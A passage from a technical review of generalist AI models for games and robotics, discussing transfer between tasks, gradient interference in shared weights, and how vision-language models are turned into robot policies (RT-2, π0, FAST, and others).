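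ByteDance Seed instead built Lumine by training a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model on 1,731 hours of one game, Genshin Impact, followed by much smaller sets of instruction and reasoning data. Lumine completed a five-hour storyline in real time with roughly human efficiency. Without further training, it also finished the opening chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which is about five hours long, and a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves. A model trained on one game can therefore play others if the controls match. However, both games are similar to Genshin Impact, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform in racing games or chess.

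Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used no language in *NitroGen*. They found public videos with an on-screen picture of the player's gamepad, and trained a separate network to read the buttons and joysticks from that picture. It identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. This gave them 40,000 hours of labelled play from more than 1,000 games without having to record demonstrations. NitroGen then learned by behaviour cloning to predict the next 16 gamepad actions from one frame.

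The NitroGen paper measures transfer by leaving one game out of training, fine-tuning the model on a limited amount of data from that game, and comparing it with an identical network trained from scratch with the same data and computation. Earlier training improved task completion by 10% on average in a game with an overhead view and by 25% in a 3D action game. These are relative gains, so a 25% gain could mean a rise from 40% to 50%. With 30 hours of data from the 3D game, combat improved by 52%, but tasks specific to that game improved by only 5%.

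This pattern makes sense because dodging and walking recur across games, while a mechanic unique to one game has to be learned in that game. NitroGen has no language model, so it cannot follow instructions or plan far ahead.

By late 2026, general models could play many simple games without game-specific training. *AutoPILOT* (2026) tested software that connects GPT-6.1 Sol to 120 browser games. The model succeeded in 68.6% of real-time episodes when one call could cover many steps of play, compared with 38.3% under another set-up. In games where standing still risks failure, the figures were 62.5% and 16.7%. These results make it seem less likely that the poor scores of untuned Gemini models in 2025 reflected a lasting limit, although browser games differ from large 3D worlds.

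### Breadth and peak strength

The systems known for beating the best humans at a game were specialists, built for one game rather than for acceptable play across many. OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions in 2019, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the league for top players in StarCraft II. Both used observations, rewards and training specific to their game. They also read the game through a software interface instead of from the screen, so they avoided much of the work SIMA 2 has to do.

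MuZero (2019) mastered Go, chess, shogi and many Atari games without being told the rules, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each network was a specialist.

As far as published results show, no generalist has reached peak strength in a major competitive game. Lumine played through a storyline at human-like speed, and SIMA 2's scores were compared with people's, but neither agent had to beat a strong opponent. Generalists have not reached that level partly because most of them learned mainly by copying ordinary human play.

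Reinforcement learning could push them further, but it needs a reward for each game. *Player-1* (2026) notes that writing rewards for many commercial games is difficult to scale. It instead introduces 16 artificial games built around skills that recur across real ones, such as precise aiming, in the hope that the agent will carry those skills over to real games.

Developers have also mostly not aimed for peak strength, so the fact that generalists haven't reached it is weak evidence that they can't. With enough reinforcement learning on StarCraft II, one of these agents might well become a champion, but it would have to keep its skill in other games to remain a generalist.

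For some uses, breadth matters more than skill at a single game. *PlayCraft* (2026) uses general models as automatic players that try out new games and report on the experience to help designers. A studio can test an unfinished game with an average player that can start right away, but not with an agent that plays only StarCraft, however well it plays.

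## What tasks gain and lose by sharing weights

When one network learns many tasks, every training example changes weights that the other tasks also use. On Atari games, Gato scored well below a network of the same size trained only on those games, while Game-TARS got better at Minecraft after training on other games. The mathematics of a single training step explains how both can happen.

### How a training step for one task affects another

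A developer who trains one network on several tasks minimises a weighted sum of their losses:

L(θ) = Σ_i w_i · L_i(θ)

Here θ stands for the shared weights, L_i is the loss on task i, and w_i sets how much that task counts. Developers often set w_i through the training mix, so if a tenth of the examples come from task i, w_i is roughly 0.1.

The gradient of a task's loss, g_i = ∇L_i(θ), points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. If a step of size η uses only task B, the loss on task A changes by approximately

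ΔL_A ≈ −η · (g_A · g_B)

The inner product g_A · g_B multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. Training on B improves A if this sum is positive and makes A worse if it is negative.

Suppose a humanoid robot has to learn to walk up to a door and close it, and also to pick up an object while standing still. Suppose also that its network has only two weights, and that the gradient of the loss is (3, 1) for the door task and (−1, 1) for the picking task. The inner product of the gradients is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, a gradient step on the door task raises the picking loss by about 0.2, which is as much as a step on the picking task would lower it.

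If the two tasks have equal weight, the combined gradient is (1, 1). One step then lowers the door loss by 0.4, compared with 1.0 when training on the door task alone, and leaves the picking loss unchanged. If three quarters of the data comes from the door task, the combined gradient is (2, 1), and the picking loss rises by 0.1. When two tasks conflict mildly, unequal data can therefore worsen performance on the task with less data. But if the picking gradient were (1, 1), a step on the door task would lower the picking loss by 0.4, twice as much as a step on picking itself.

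Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMerge-OPD*, found a similar failure when they fine-tuned a humanoid model jointly on closing a door, opening an oven, and bending to grasp an object in place. The model almost completely lost the bend-and-grasp skill, although a copy trained on that task alone kept it. Merging the weights of separately trained copies had the same effect, and the merged model kept sending walking commands when the robot should have stood still. They also cite an experiment with another model in which joint training raised the score on one real-robot task from 52 to 92 and lowered the score on another from 100 to 33.3.

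### How much gradients conflict in practice

Researchers usually measure conflict between two gradients by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposed. *MorphAct* (2026) reports these cosines for a robot policy with 65 tasks. In the part of the network that produces actions, 48% of the cosines between different tasks were negative, but so were 43% of those between two batches from the same task. A negative cosine in one batch is therefore mostly noise, and the 48% is not evidence that nearly half the tasks were incompatible. One step on a task raised another task's loss by at most 0.80%, though small effects can add up over thousands of steps.

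*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) links conflicts between robots' gradients to performance, using recordings of many varied simulated robot bodies. Robots whose gradients agreed better with the others' gained more from joint training, with a correlation of 0.815. Conflicts became more frequent as the researchers added more varied bodies or more recordings of poor performance. They measured the correlation on a dataset in which 70% of the recordings showed poor performance. The correlation doesn't prove that conflict caused the losses in performance, since an unusual body might cause both.

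Images can also make sharing weights harder. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) compares agents trained on text versions of a set of environments with agents trained on image versions. Training on all the environments together instead of separately lowered performance by 1.3% with text and 10.7% with images. The underlying task logic was the same in both versions, so the extra loss must have come from how the agents perceived the tasks. This is another reason for caution about treating language models as a precedent.

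*DyGRO-VLA* (2026) lists three remedies: changing the weights w_i, adjusting conflicting gradients, and routing different inputs through different parts of the network. Routing works partly by reducing sharing.

Yang and colleagues instead trained a specialist for each task, merged their weights, and then let the merged model act while the relevant specialist corrected it. The resulting model succeeded in 26 of 30 episodes, compared with 22 of 30 for joint fine-tuning from the same merged weights, a difference that could easily be chance. The method also fails the independence test, as does the similar method of distilling several hand-control specialists into one network.

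### Limited capacity and conflicting demonstrations

A network can also perform worse because it has too few parameters to represent every task well. A larger network can reduce conflict between tasks too, since it has more room to keep incompatible behaviours apart. If a larger model removes the drop in performance, limited capacity was probably part of the problem.

Conflicting demonstrations cause a different kind of loss. Suppose half the demonstrators steer a robot arm to the left of a cup, recorded as −1, and half steer to the right, recorded as +1. A network that outputs one number and minimises the squared error Σ_k (a − a_k)² learns the average, 0, and drives the arm into the cup. A network that predicts probabilities for different actions, as Gato does, can represent both routes, but it still has to stick to one of them.

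Combining datasets can introduce disagreements between demonstrations, but training separate policies doesn't necessarily remove them. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (AutoLab and Anyverse Dynamics, 2026) analysed 20,000 demonstrations of simulated household tasks. In 161 of the 200 demonstrations of organising a toolbox, people opened the lid before collecting the tools. In the other 39, they first picked up a tool and put it back. People put a drill in the toolbox in 30 demonstrations, but they did so after 16 different combinations of earlier actions, with at most five examples of each. A specialist trained only on toolboxes would face the same variation.

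### Robots from many laboratories

In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) tested whether a robot policy benefits from other laboratories' data. They pooled 60 datasets covering 22 robots, but their experiments used data from only nine robot arms. They converted the recordings to a common format, with a camera image and an instruction as input and seven numbers for hand and gripper movement as output. They did not align the robots' coordinate systems, so the same seven numbers could produce very different movements on two robots.

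The team trained two models on the pooled data. RT-1-X had 35 million parameters, and RT-2-X had 55 billion and started from a vision-language model. They compared these models with each laboratory's own method and with an RT-1 network trained only on that laboratory's dataset. RT-1 and RT-1-X have the same architecture, so comparing them gives the clearest measure of transfer.

On small datasets, RT-1-X beat the laboratory's own method in four of five cases. Its average success rate was 50% higher, in relative terms, than that of either the laboratories' methods or RT-1. The results on large datasets were quite different:

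| Test | Laboratory's own method | RT-1, one dataset | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge dataset, tested at Stanford | 13% | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| Bridge dataset, tested at Berkeley | 13% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google robot, six skills | Not reported | 92% | 73% | 91% |

Pooling made the small network worse in all three tests. O'Neill and colleagues attributed this to underfitting, meaning the network was too small to fit the larger dataset. They also wrote that RT-2-X outperformed both baselines, but compared with RT-1 it scored higher in one test, tied in another and scored one point lower in the third. RT-2-X had about 1,570 times as many parameters as RT-1 and had learned from web data. The table therefore shows that a very large shared model can roughly match a small specialist, but it doesn't show that sharing improved the large model.

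A fairer comparison in the same paper uses RT-2, a model of the same size trained only on web data and the Google robot's data. On unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and environments, RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X scored 61%, so the other robots' data made no difference. But RT-2-X did much better on skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings, scoring 75.8% to RT-2's 27.3%. When the team removed the Bridge dataset, which contained those skills, its score fell to 42.8%. This is strong evidence that a skill can transfer from one robot arm to another, but not that a robot improves at skills for which it already has plenty of data.

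### One model for several benchmarks

By 2026, developers could start from much better vision-language models. In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) added a small action-producing network to one of these to make a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. They trained it separately on each of several simulated benchmarks, then trained a single model on all of them together. To accommodate different robot bodies, they simply padded every action with zeros to a length of 32.

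| Benchmark | Separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (single arm), average of four parts | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot, varied scenes | 70.2% | 69.8% |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot, matched scenes | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (two arms), clean scenes | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 88.3% | 87.8% |
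| RoboCasa-GR1 (humanoid) | 53.8% | 57.3% |

The LIBERO figures here are averages of the four published part scores. The paper reports 98.8% for the separate model, which doesn't match its part scores and would overstate how much sharing lowered performance.

This is good evidence that shared and separate models perform equally well, at least between versions of one design. The shared model came within two points of the separate models on every benchmark except the humanoid one, where it did better. The humanoid gain may reflect transfer, but Ye and colleagues caution that the shared model was trained at a larger scale and that comparisons at similar computing budgets should use the separate models. They also found that the shared model improved with larger training batches. The separate models were also fairly general, since the humanoid model alone covered 24 tasks.

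Increasing the shared model from two to four billion parameters raised its score by 18.1 points on the WidowX benchmark and 6.6 on the humanoid one, but going to eight billion added less than one point. Four billion parameters seem to have been enough for this amount of data.

The order of training mattered too. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues trained the model on Open X-Embodiment data before fine-tuning it on the humanoid benchmark, and its score fell from 53.8% to 27.8%. With only ten demonstrations per task, it fell from 9.8% to 1.2%, so other robots' data doesn't always help when task data is scarce. On the two-armed benchmark, data from more similar robots raised success from 50.3% to 63.6% when task data was scarce, but by only 0.4 points when task data was plentiful. The same data still lowered performance on the humanoid.

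### Which extra data helps

Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, compared types of additional data more systematically. They started with 523 hours of demonstrations covering 403 tasks, then trained 89 policies with different combinations of extra data and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real attempts.

The training loss was a weighted sum of two parts, one for continuous robot actions and one for text or other discrete tokens. A captioned photograph contributes only to the text part, but its gradient changes the shared vision-language network, so web data can directly affect how a robot moves.

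Several types of data helped the policies handle new tasks, changed scenes and unfamiliar instructions:

- ordinary image-and-text data, such as questions about where objects are
- written descriptions of the robot's movements
- human videos with written descriptions
- demonstrations from other robots

Demonstrations from other robots helped most when the team used them early in training and then trained on the target robot alone. General image-and-text data remained useful in the later phase, perhaps because it kept the network from forgetting what it had learned from the web. Results from Google's PaLM-E had already suggested that web and robot data could help each other.

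Training the network to also predict actions as discrete tokens brought no significant benefit. One kind, FAST tokens, made the policies worse at new tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest that these tokens preserve so much detail that the network learns exact movements instead of general features. Action codes learned from video helped only when robot data was scarce.

None of the additional data produced a statistically significant change in performance on tasks the robot had already trained on. This fits the Open X-Embodiment results, where a large model learned new skills from other robots' data but showed no clear advantage on familiar ones. A benchmark that tests only trained tasks may easily miss the benefit of broad data.

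Training on all the useful data types together also seems to make later specialisation easier. After this training, the team fine-tuned the model on three long tasks, such as packing items into a string bag, with 200 demonstrations each. It completed 90.2% of the steps on average, an improvement of 22.8% over a model pretrained only on the original robot data and 42.9% over single-task policies trained from scratch. This is a good result if judged by how little extra training a new task needs, although that measure leaves out the earlier training.

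The findings of Lin and colleagues and Ye and colleagues about other robots' data are probably compatible, despite appearing to disagree. Lin and colleagues used a selected part of Open X-Embodiment with the same observation and action format as their own robot, which is also a pair of arms. The humanoid in the StarVLA-α experiment was a much poorer match.

### A shared model against a bank of policies

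Anyverse Dynamics and AutoLab, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, recently found that separate policies outperformed a shared model on BEHAVIOR 2026, a benchmark of 100 simulated household tasks. Each task has 200 human demonstrations, which average almost six minutes. The shared model completed the whole task in 27.2% of 1,000 episodes, compared with 40.6% for a bank of policies trained on subsets of the tasks.

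The bank assigned each task to a policy in advance, based on earlier evaluations. On the first 50 tasks it used 25 checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights). Each checkpoint covered two tasks on average, so they were narrow generalists more than true specialists.

A gap of 13.4 points over 1,000 episodes is too large to dismiss as noise, but AutoLab and Anyverse Dynamics acknowledge that it combines the effects of specialisation, checkpoint selection and execution settings. Choosing the best checkpoint and settings for each task would raise the score even if every checkpoint had trained on all 100 tasks. The bank also had many more parameters in total, though it used only one policy per episode. The result shows that a team can score higher on this benchmark with many policies than with one, but not how much of the gain comes from reduced interference.

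Another of their experiments shows how much broad training can help a narrower policy. The team trained policies on 12 tasks from different starting points. Starting from a general vision-language model gave 13.3% success, and first teaching that model to predict robot actions as tokens gave 20.8%. Starting from a policy pretrained on all 100 tasks gave 39.7%. Training on many tasks before specialising therefore worked best, much as Physical Intelligence did with laundry folding. AutoLab and Anyverse Dynamics suggest that developers might distil the bank back into one model, or combine a shared backbone with several small action networks, but have not yet tested either idea with equal parameters and computation.

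### When sharing pays, and how to compare fairly

Sharing weights looks most worthwhile when each task has little data, the robots have similar bodies and action formats, and the model is large enough to hold all the tasks. It is also the better choice for a robot that has to follow unfamiliar instructions, since no one can train a specialist for a request nobody anticipated. Similarity between the robots seems to matter more than scarcity of data, since even a task with ten demonstrations can suffer from joint training or pretraining on data from a very different body.

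Separate policies make more sense when a task already has plenty of data, when similar scenes require incompatible movements, or when a deadline forces the developer to use a small network. The evidence favours starting these specialists from broadly trained weights rather than from scratch.

A fair test of weight sharing must give the generalist and the specialist the same starting weights and the same data for the task being tested. If the specialist starts from a model trained on all the tasks and outscores the generalist, the result can be evidence against using a single final set of weights, but not against shared training.

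Holding parameters equal is less straightforward, because the generalist can be matched to each specialist or to all of them combined. Twenty-five specialists that are each as large as the generalist have 25 times its parameters in total, while specialists that match its size only when combined must be much smaller. The first comparison uses the same size of model in each episode, which matters for speed. The second is more relevant to an operator with limited storage. A study should report both figures.

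A fair comparison between a generalist and specialists must also account for computation. Suppose a generalist trains for 100,000 steps on ten tasks in equal proportions. A specialist trained for 10,000 steps with the same batch size processes as many examples of its task as the generalist did, so any difference in their scores on that task is a reasonable measure of transfer. If each specialist instead trains for 100,000 steps, the ten specialists together use ten times as much computation as the generalist, and the difference in scores reflects both separate weights and additional training.

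Tuning effort is the easiest factor to overlook when comparing a generalist with a bank of specialists. If a team tries five checkpoints and several execution settings for each specialist, it should tune the generalist with comparable effort, and choose checkpoints and settings using episodes that it doesn't reuse in the final test. The generalist can also use different execution settings for each task while keeping one set of weights. Comparing this version with the bank would show how much of the bank's advantage comes from separate weights.

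## From vision-language model to motor commands

Most of the robot policies in the last section started from a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text to produce text. A VLM can recognise a sponge and explain what it is for, but its training includes no motor commands. Developers first used VLMs to write plans for other systems, then had them write motor commands as if they were words, and later attached a component that outputs movement directly.

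### Plans in text, with separate skills

Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) turned Google's language model PaLM into a robot planner called PaLM-E. As in Gato, each word token has a vector. The team trained encoders that convert an observation, such as a camera image or a list of object positions, into several vectors the same length as the word vectors. These go among the word vectors, so an image can appear anywhere in a sentence that a word could. Unlike Gato, which learned everything from scratch, PaLM-E started from a trained language model. The largest version had 562 billion parameters, over 470 times as many as Gato.

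PaLM-E outputs only text. If a person tells the robot about a spilled drink, the model might generate "find a sponge" as the first step, and a separate policy, RT-1, then moves the robot. The software adds the completed step and a new camera image to the prompt, and PaLM-E generates the next step. Because it receives a new image each time, it can change the plan if a step fails or someone moves the sponge.

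PaLM-E can only combine the small set of skills that the separate policies have. It therefore fails the independence test by design, and the set-up is close to Drexler's picture of services that call on other services.

As a planner, though, PaLM-E gave much better evidence of transfer than Gato had. In one simulated environment, the model had to work out which coloured blocks to move before it could grasp or stack another. Driess and colleagues gave it only 320 examples of each task. A version trained on this environment alone succeeded 30.6% of the time at grasping and 32.9% at stacking. Adding web images, text and data from two other robot environments to the training data raised these rates to 74.1% and 74.6%. Both versions started from the same language model and image encoder, so the comparison is fairly clean. Robot data made up only 8.9% of the full mix, which suggests that web data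 accounted for much of the improvement, although the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the other robots' data.

The gain nearly disappeared with the full set of 96,000 training scenes. The version trained only on this environment scored 96.0% and 93.4%, and the broadly trained one scored 97.5% and 95.2%. Even with few examples, a different encoder that represents each object separately reached 82.5% and 76.2% without any web images. For a narrow puzzle like this, a well-chosen input format helped at least as much as broad training.

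### Motor commands written as words

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate policy and trained the VLM to output the motor commands itself. It used two existing VLMs, PaLI-X with up to 55 billion parameters and PaLM-E with 12 billion.

The model receives a camera image and a question asking what action the robot should take to carry out an instruction. It answers with eight whole numbers, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The first shows whether the task is finished, the next three move the hand, the three after that rotate it, and the last sets the gripper. The software divides the range of each movement into 256 bins, so a number near 128 is near the middle of the range. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. PaLM-E did not, so the team reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to represent actions. During robot tasks the software permits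 only valid action tokens, while for other questions the model can use its whole vocabulary.

This is behaviour cloning with a next-token loss, as in Gato. The important difference is that the network had already learned from web data. Brohan and colleagues continued to draw between a third and a half of the training examples from web data so that the model would retain what it had learned.

The robot data came from 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months. The main baseline was the small RT-1 network from the last section, which was trained on the same robot data but did not start from a VLM.

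| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 from PaLI-X (55 billion) | RT-2 from PaLM-E (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Instructions that need outside knowledge | 17% | 60% | 40% |

The last row includes instructions such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, or a banana to the sum of two plus one. None of the robot recordings contained anything like this, so the knowledge must have come from the web data. On familiar tasks, the web data gave RT-2 no advantage over RT-1. RT-1 also handles over 200 tasks, so the tie doesn't show that RT-2 would match a specialist trained for one of them.

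Size alone did not produce the gain. A five-billion-parameter version trained from scratch on the robot data succeeded at only 9% of the unfamiliar tasks, far below the much smaller RT-1. Starting from the trained VLM raised this to 42%, and also keeping web data in the training mix raised it to 44%. At 55 billion parameters, these two methods reached 52% and 63%.

Web data can teach a model what objects are for, but RT-2 did not learn any new movements from it. RT-2 could carry a can to a photograph of a singer because its robot data already included carrying cans. It did poorly at wiping with or folding a towel, using tools, and grasping an object by its handle. In a related set-up that pushes objects around a table, the robot went to the right object but could not control it, and a pen rolled off the edge. Brohan and colleagues thought the robot data covered too narrow a range of skills.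 This fits a later result from O'Neill and colleagues, in which RT-2-X gained skills from another robot's recordings.

The same method soon became available to other laboratories. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 970,000 demonstrations from the Open X-Embodiment collection. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains that OpenVLA's 256 bins cover only the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded values, so a few extreme movements do not widen every bin. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), OpenVLA matches RT-2-X, which has nearly eight times as many parameters.

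### Why one token per value fails for fast movement

RT-2 outputs eight tokens per command and at most about five commands a second, or 40 tokens a second. Folding a shirt with the two arms Physical Intelligence used would take far more. Each arm has six joints and a gripper, so a command for both has 14 values. At one token per value and 50 commands a second, that comes to 700 tokens a second.

A language model generates tokens one at a time. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) found that a model of about three billion parameters took about three quarters of a second to generate 30 to 60 action tokens. At that pace, generating one second of movement would take roughly ten seconds.

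Repeated tokens also cause a problem in training. With 256 bins and 50 commands a second, a joint that takes ten seconds to move steadily through its whole range crosses about half a bin per command (256 / 500), so about half of its tokens repeat the previous one. The network can then get a low loss by copying the last token, which teaches it very little about the task.

Pertsch and colleagues isolated this effect with a toy problem. They trained a small network to write out, token by token, a smooth curve through four given points. It did well when the curve had 25 steps. As they raised the number towards 800, the error rose steeply until the network just repeated the first value, although the curves were no more complicated. On real robots, policies trained with one token per value made no progress at clearing a table (20 commands a second) or folding shirts (50 commands a second).

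### Continuous output in π0

Physical Intelligence had already avoided action tokens in π0. The model predicts 50 future actions together as an "action chunk", which the robot then executes. The company built π0 by adding an "action expert" with 300 million parameters to PaliGemma, a VLM with three billion. The action expert is a second set of weights that handles joint readings and movements, using the VLM's internal representations of the images and instruction.

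The action expert learns by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into an action chunk in a few steps. In training, the software takes a recorded chunk A and a chunk of random noise ε, picks a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network receives the mixture and the observation o, and predicts the direction from the noise to the recording. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over recordings, noise and values of τ:

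L(θ) = E ‖v_θ(A^τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

(Physical Intelligence printed the target as ε − A, but its own sampling rule requires the opposite sign.)

To produce a movement, the software starts from fresh noise at τ = 0 and repeats this step ten times:

A^(τ+0.1) = A^τ + 0.1 · v_θ(A^τ, o)

For example, if a chunk had a single value, with a correct command of 0.8 and starting noise of −0.2, the direction would be 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0. Each step would add 0.1, so the value would reach 0.8 after ten steps. A real chunk for two arms has 700 values, and the network updates all of them at once. The VLM processes the images and instruction once per chunk, while the small action expert runs ten times.

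In the last section, demonstrations passed a cup on the left (−1) or right (+1), and the network averaged them and drove into the cup. Starting from a random value prevents this, even with a squared error. Early on, the predicted direction points towards the average. As τ grows, the noisy value indicates more clearly which route it belongs to, so a chunk that starts above zero ends near +1 and one that starts below zero ends near −1.

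Physical Intelligence trained π0 on public datasets and about 10,000 hours of its own recordings, which covered seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks. It then trained OpenVLA and the smaller Octo on the same mix and compared all three models on five tasks, with ten attempts each. π0 did best on all five by a wide margin, with near-perfect scores on folding shirts and the easier table-clearing task.

It is harder to tell how much of this came from the VLM. Physical Intelligence also trained a 470-million-parameter version that did not start from a VLM, and it still beat OpenVLA and Octo. OpenVLA could not output action chunks, so the result is better evidence about the output format than about web knowledge. The full π0 followed spoken-style instructions much better than the small version, but it was also seven times as large, and the company acknowledged that it could not separate the effect of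 size from that of VLM pretraining.

### Compressing movement into fewer tokens

Pertsch and colleagues, some of them also at Physical Intelligence, showed that action tokens could work after all if the software compressed the movement first. Their method, FAST, resembles the compression in JPEG images. One second of a joint's movement at 50 commands a second is a list of 50 values a_t. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the list as the weights of 50 cosine waves. Apart from a scaling constant, the weight of wave k is

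c_k = Σ_t a_t · cos(π(t + ½)k / 50), with t running from 0 to 49

The first wave (k = 0) gives the average level, the next few give the overall shape, and the later ones describe rapid jitter. Smooth movements have most of their weight in the first few waves. The software multiplies every weight by 10 and rounds to a whole number, which turns most of the small ones into zeros. It then lists the weights for all the joints, starting with the slowest waves, and merges common number sequences, including long runs of zeros, into single tokens. It reverses these steps to recover the movement, with a small loss of precision from the rounding.

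| Recordings | Values per command | Commands per second | Tokens per second, one per value | Tokens per second, FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Table clearing | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Shirt folding, two arms | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

FAST needs roughly 30 tokens per arm for most of these, even when the number of commands rises steeply. Each token therefore adds information about the movement, and the network can no longer predict it well by just copying earlier tokens.

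A version of π0 with FAST tokens matched the flow-matching version across Physical Intelligence's tasks, including laundry folding, and took a fifth of the computing time to train. It also followed instructions more closely; the flow-matching version often failed to follow them on tabletop tasks in unfamiliar settings. But the FAST version took about 750 milliseconds to generate each one-second chunk of actions, compared with 100 for the flow-matching version, because every token requires another pass through the full language model.

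Pertsch and colleagues found that their fixed formula worked at least as well as a learned compression network. *FASTer* (2025) later reported better results with learned codes and a decoder that generates tokens in blocks. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) instead replaced OpenVLA's token output with a small network that outputs continuous values.

### One model in unfamiliar homes

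With π0, Physical Intelligence had sometimes used a second VLM to break a job into steps, much as PaLM-E did. In *π0.5* (2025), a single model first writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then outputs the movements for it. Its training data included recordings from several kinds of robot, web images and text, and written descriptions of steps. Only about 400 hours came from mobile robots doing household work.

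The company tested π0.5 by having robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in three homes that were not in its training data. This is a harder test than RT-2's unfamiliar desks and backgrounds, because the rooms, furniture and objects are all new and a job can take many minutes. In a separate experiment, scores rose as the training data covered more locations. With about 100 locations, the model scored almost as well as a version trained on data from the test locations.

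That comparison may matter more to an operator than the demonstrations, because if a new home needs no recordings of its own, extending the robot to that home costs almost nothing. But the locally trained version was still a broad household model, so the comparison does not show how the robot would measure up against a specialist built for one job. Tidying an unfamiliar kitchen also applies old skills in a new setting, which RT-2 had done well too.

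### Whether the robot model can still chat and caption

A robot model can replace captioning and dialogue services only if it keeps those abilities. The largest version of PaLM-E mostly kept them. It scored 66.1% on OK-VQA, a set of questions about images that require outside knowledge, slightly above the 64.5% of a model fine-tuned for that test. On a standard captioning benchmark, it scored 138.7 points, below the same model's 149.1.

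Larger PaLM-E models lost much less of their language ability. Driess and colleagues compared each model with the language model it came from and found that the 12-billion-parameter version lost 87.3% of its score on text-generation tests, while the 562-billion-parameter version lost 3.9%. This is discouraging for robotics, where models have to be small enough to respond quickly. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), most current VLAs use a VLM with two to four billion parameters.

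In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter VLM on robot data alone and tested it on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. The model's score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably lost the ability to give a usable answer, though it may still have recognised the objects. Mixing in an equal amount of general image-and-text data did not prevent the decline.

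The cause is the interference described in the last section, but here the training data is all of one kind, with no text examples to counteract the changes to the weights. An action expert may add to the problem, since its weights start out random and its early errors also change the VLM.

Such a collapse is not inevitable, since SIMA 2 kept most of its ability in science, mathematics and coding after training on games. Equal mixing failed in TwinBrainVLA, but that result comes from small models and one training procedure. Lin and colleagues found that image-and-text data did help their robot policies with new tasks.

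A remedy called knowledge insulation lets the action expert use the VLM's internal results but stops the expert's loss from changing the VLM's weights. The VLM learns about movement by predicting action tokens, and it can keep training on web data. At run time, the robot uses the expert's fast continuous output. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that this model followed instructions better than π0, and that it trained as quickly as the FAST version but cleared a table in half the time. The instruction-following tests measure whether the robot attempts what it was asked to do. The results support the idea that preserving the VLM helps control, but they don't show whether the model can still write good captions.

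Yu and colleagues instead kept two copies of the VLM. One stays frozen, and the other, which they call a specialist even though it handles every robot task, trains on robot data. At each layer, the trainable copy can use the frozen copy's internal results as well as its own, and a flow-matching action expert turns the result into movement. The frozen copy can still chat and caption as well as before because its weights haven't changed.

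On four simulated tasks with a WidowX arm, adding the frozen copy raised the average success rate from 55.2% to about 65%. A single VLM with eight billion parameters, roughly the size of both copies together, scored 56.3%, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. However, the StarVLA-α model from the last section scored 64.6% on the same benchmark with only one VLM. The training set-ups may differ, but it seems better training of a single copy can raise the success rate as much, at least for control.

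TwinBrainVLA is also harder to describe as one model. The operator has a single package that can talk and act, but it no longer uses the same weights to answer questions and move the arm.

### Training from scratch on robot data

The robotics company Generalist AI rejects the VLM as a starting point. It trained about 99% of the parameters of its model GEN-1 from scratch on over half a million hours of recorded physical interaction, around 50 times the size of π0's main dataset (Generalist, 2026). The company argues that researchers brought vision-language training into robotics because they lacked robot data, and it calls this training a "crutch". With enough data of its own, it can design every part of the model for physical work instead of adapting a network that others built to answer questions.

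Both sides want a broad model, but they disagree about which weights it should start from. Generalist even mocks the assumption, common among product managers in the early 2020s, that every small application would get its own specialised model.

Some of the results above fit its argument. PaLM-E gained almost nothing from broad training when the task had plenty of examples, and web training gave RT-2 no advantage on familiar tasks. RT-2's 9% score without a VLM counts against the argument, but it came from a five-billion-parameter network trained only on one laboratory's kitchen recordings, so it cannot show what training on half a million hours would do.

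Generalist claims there is growing evidence that training from scratch "always wins" with enough data and computation. Its essay doesn't report the comparison that would support this, between GEN-1 and the same network started from a VLM. The claim also seems too strong for instructions that depend on outside knowledge, such as who Taylor Swift is. More recordings of hands and objects will improve a robot's grip, but they are an inefficient way to teach it that kind of knowledge.

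### Predicting the future along with the action

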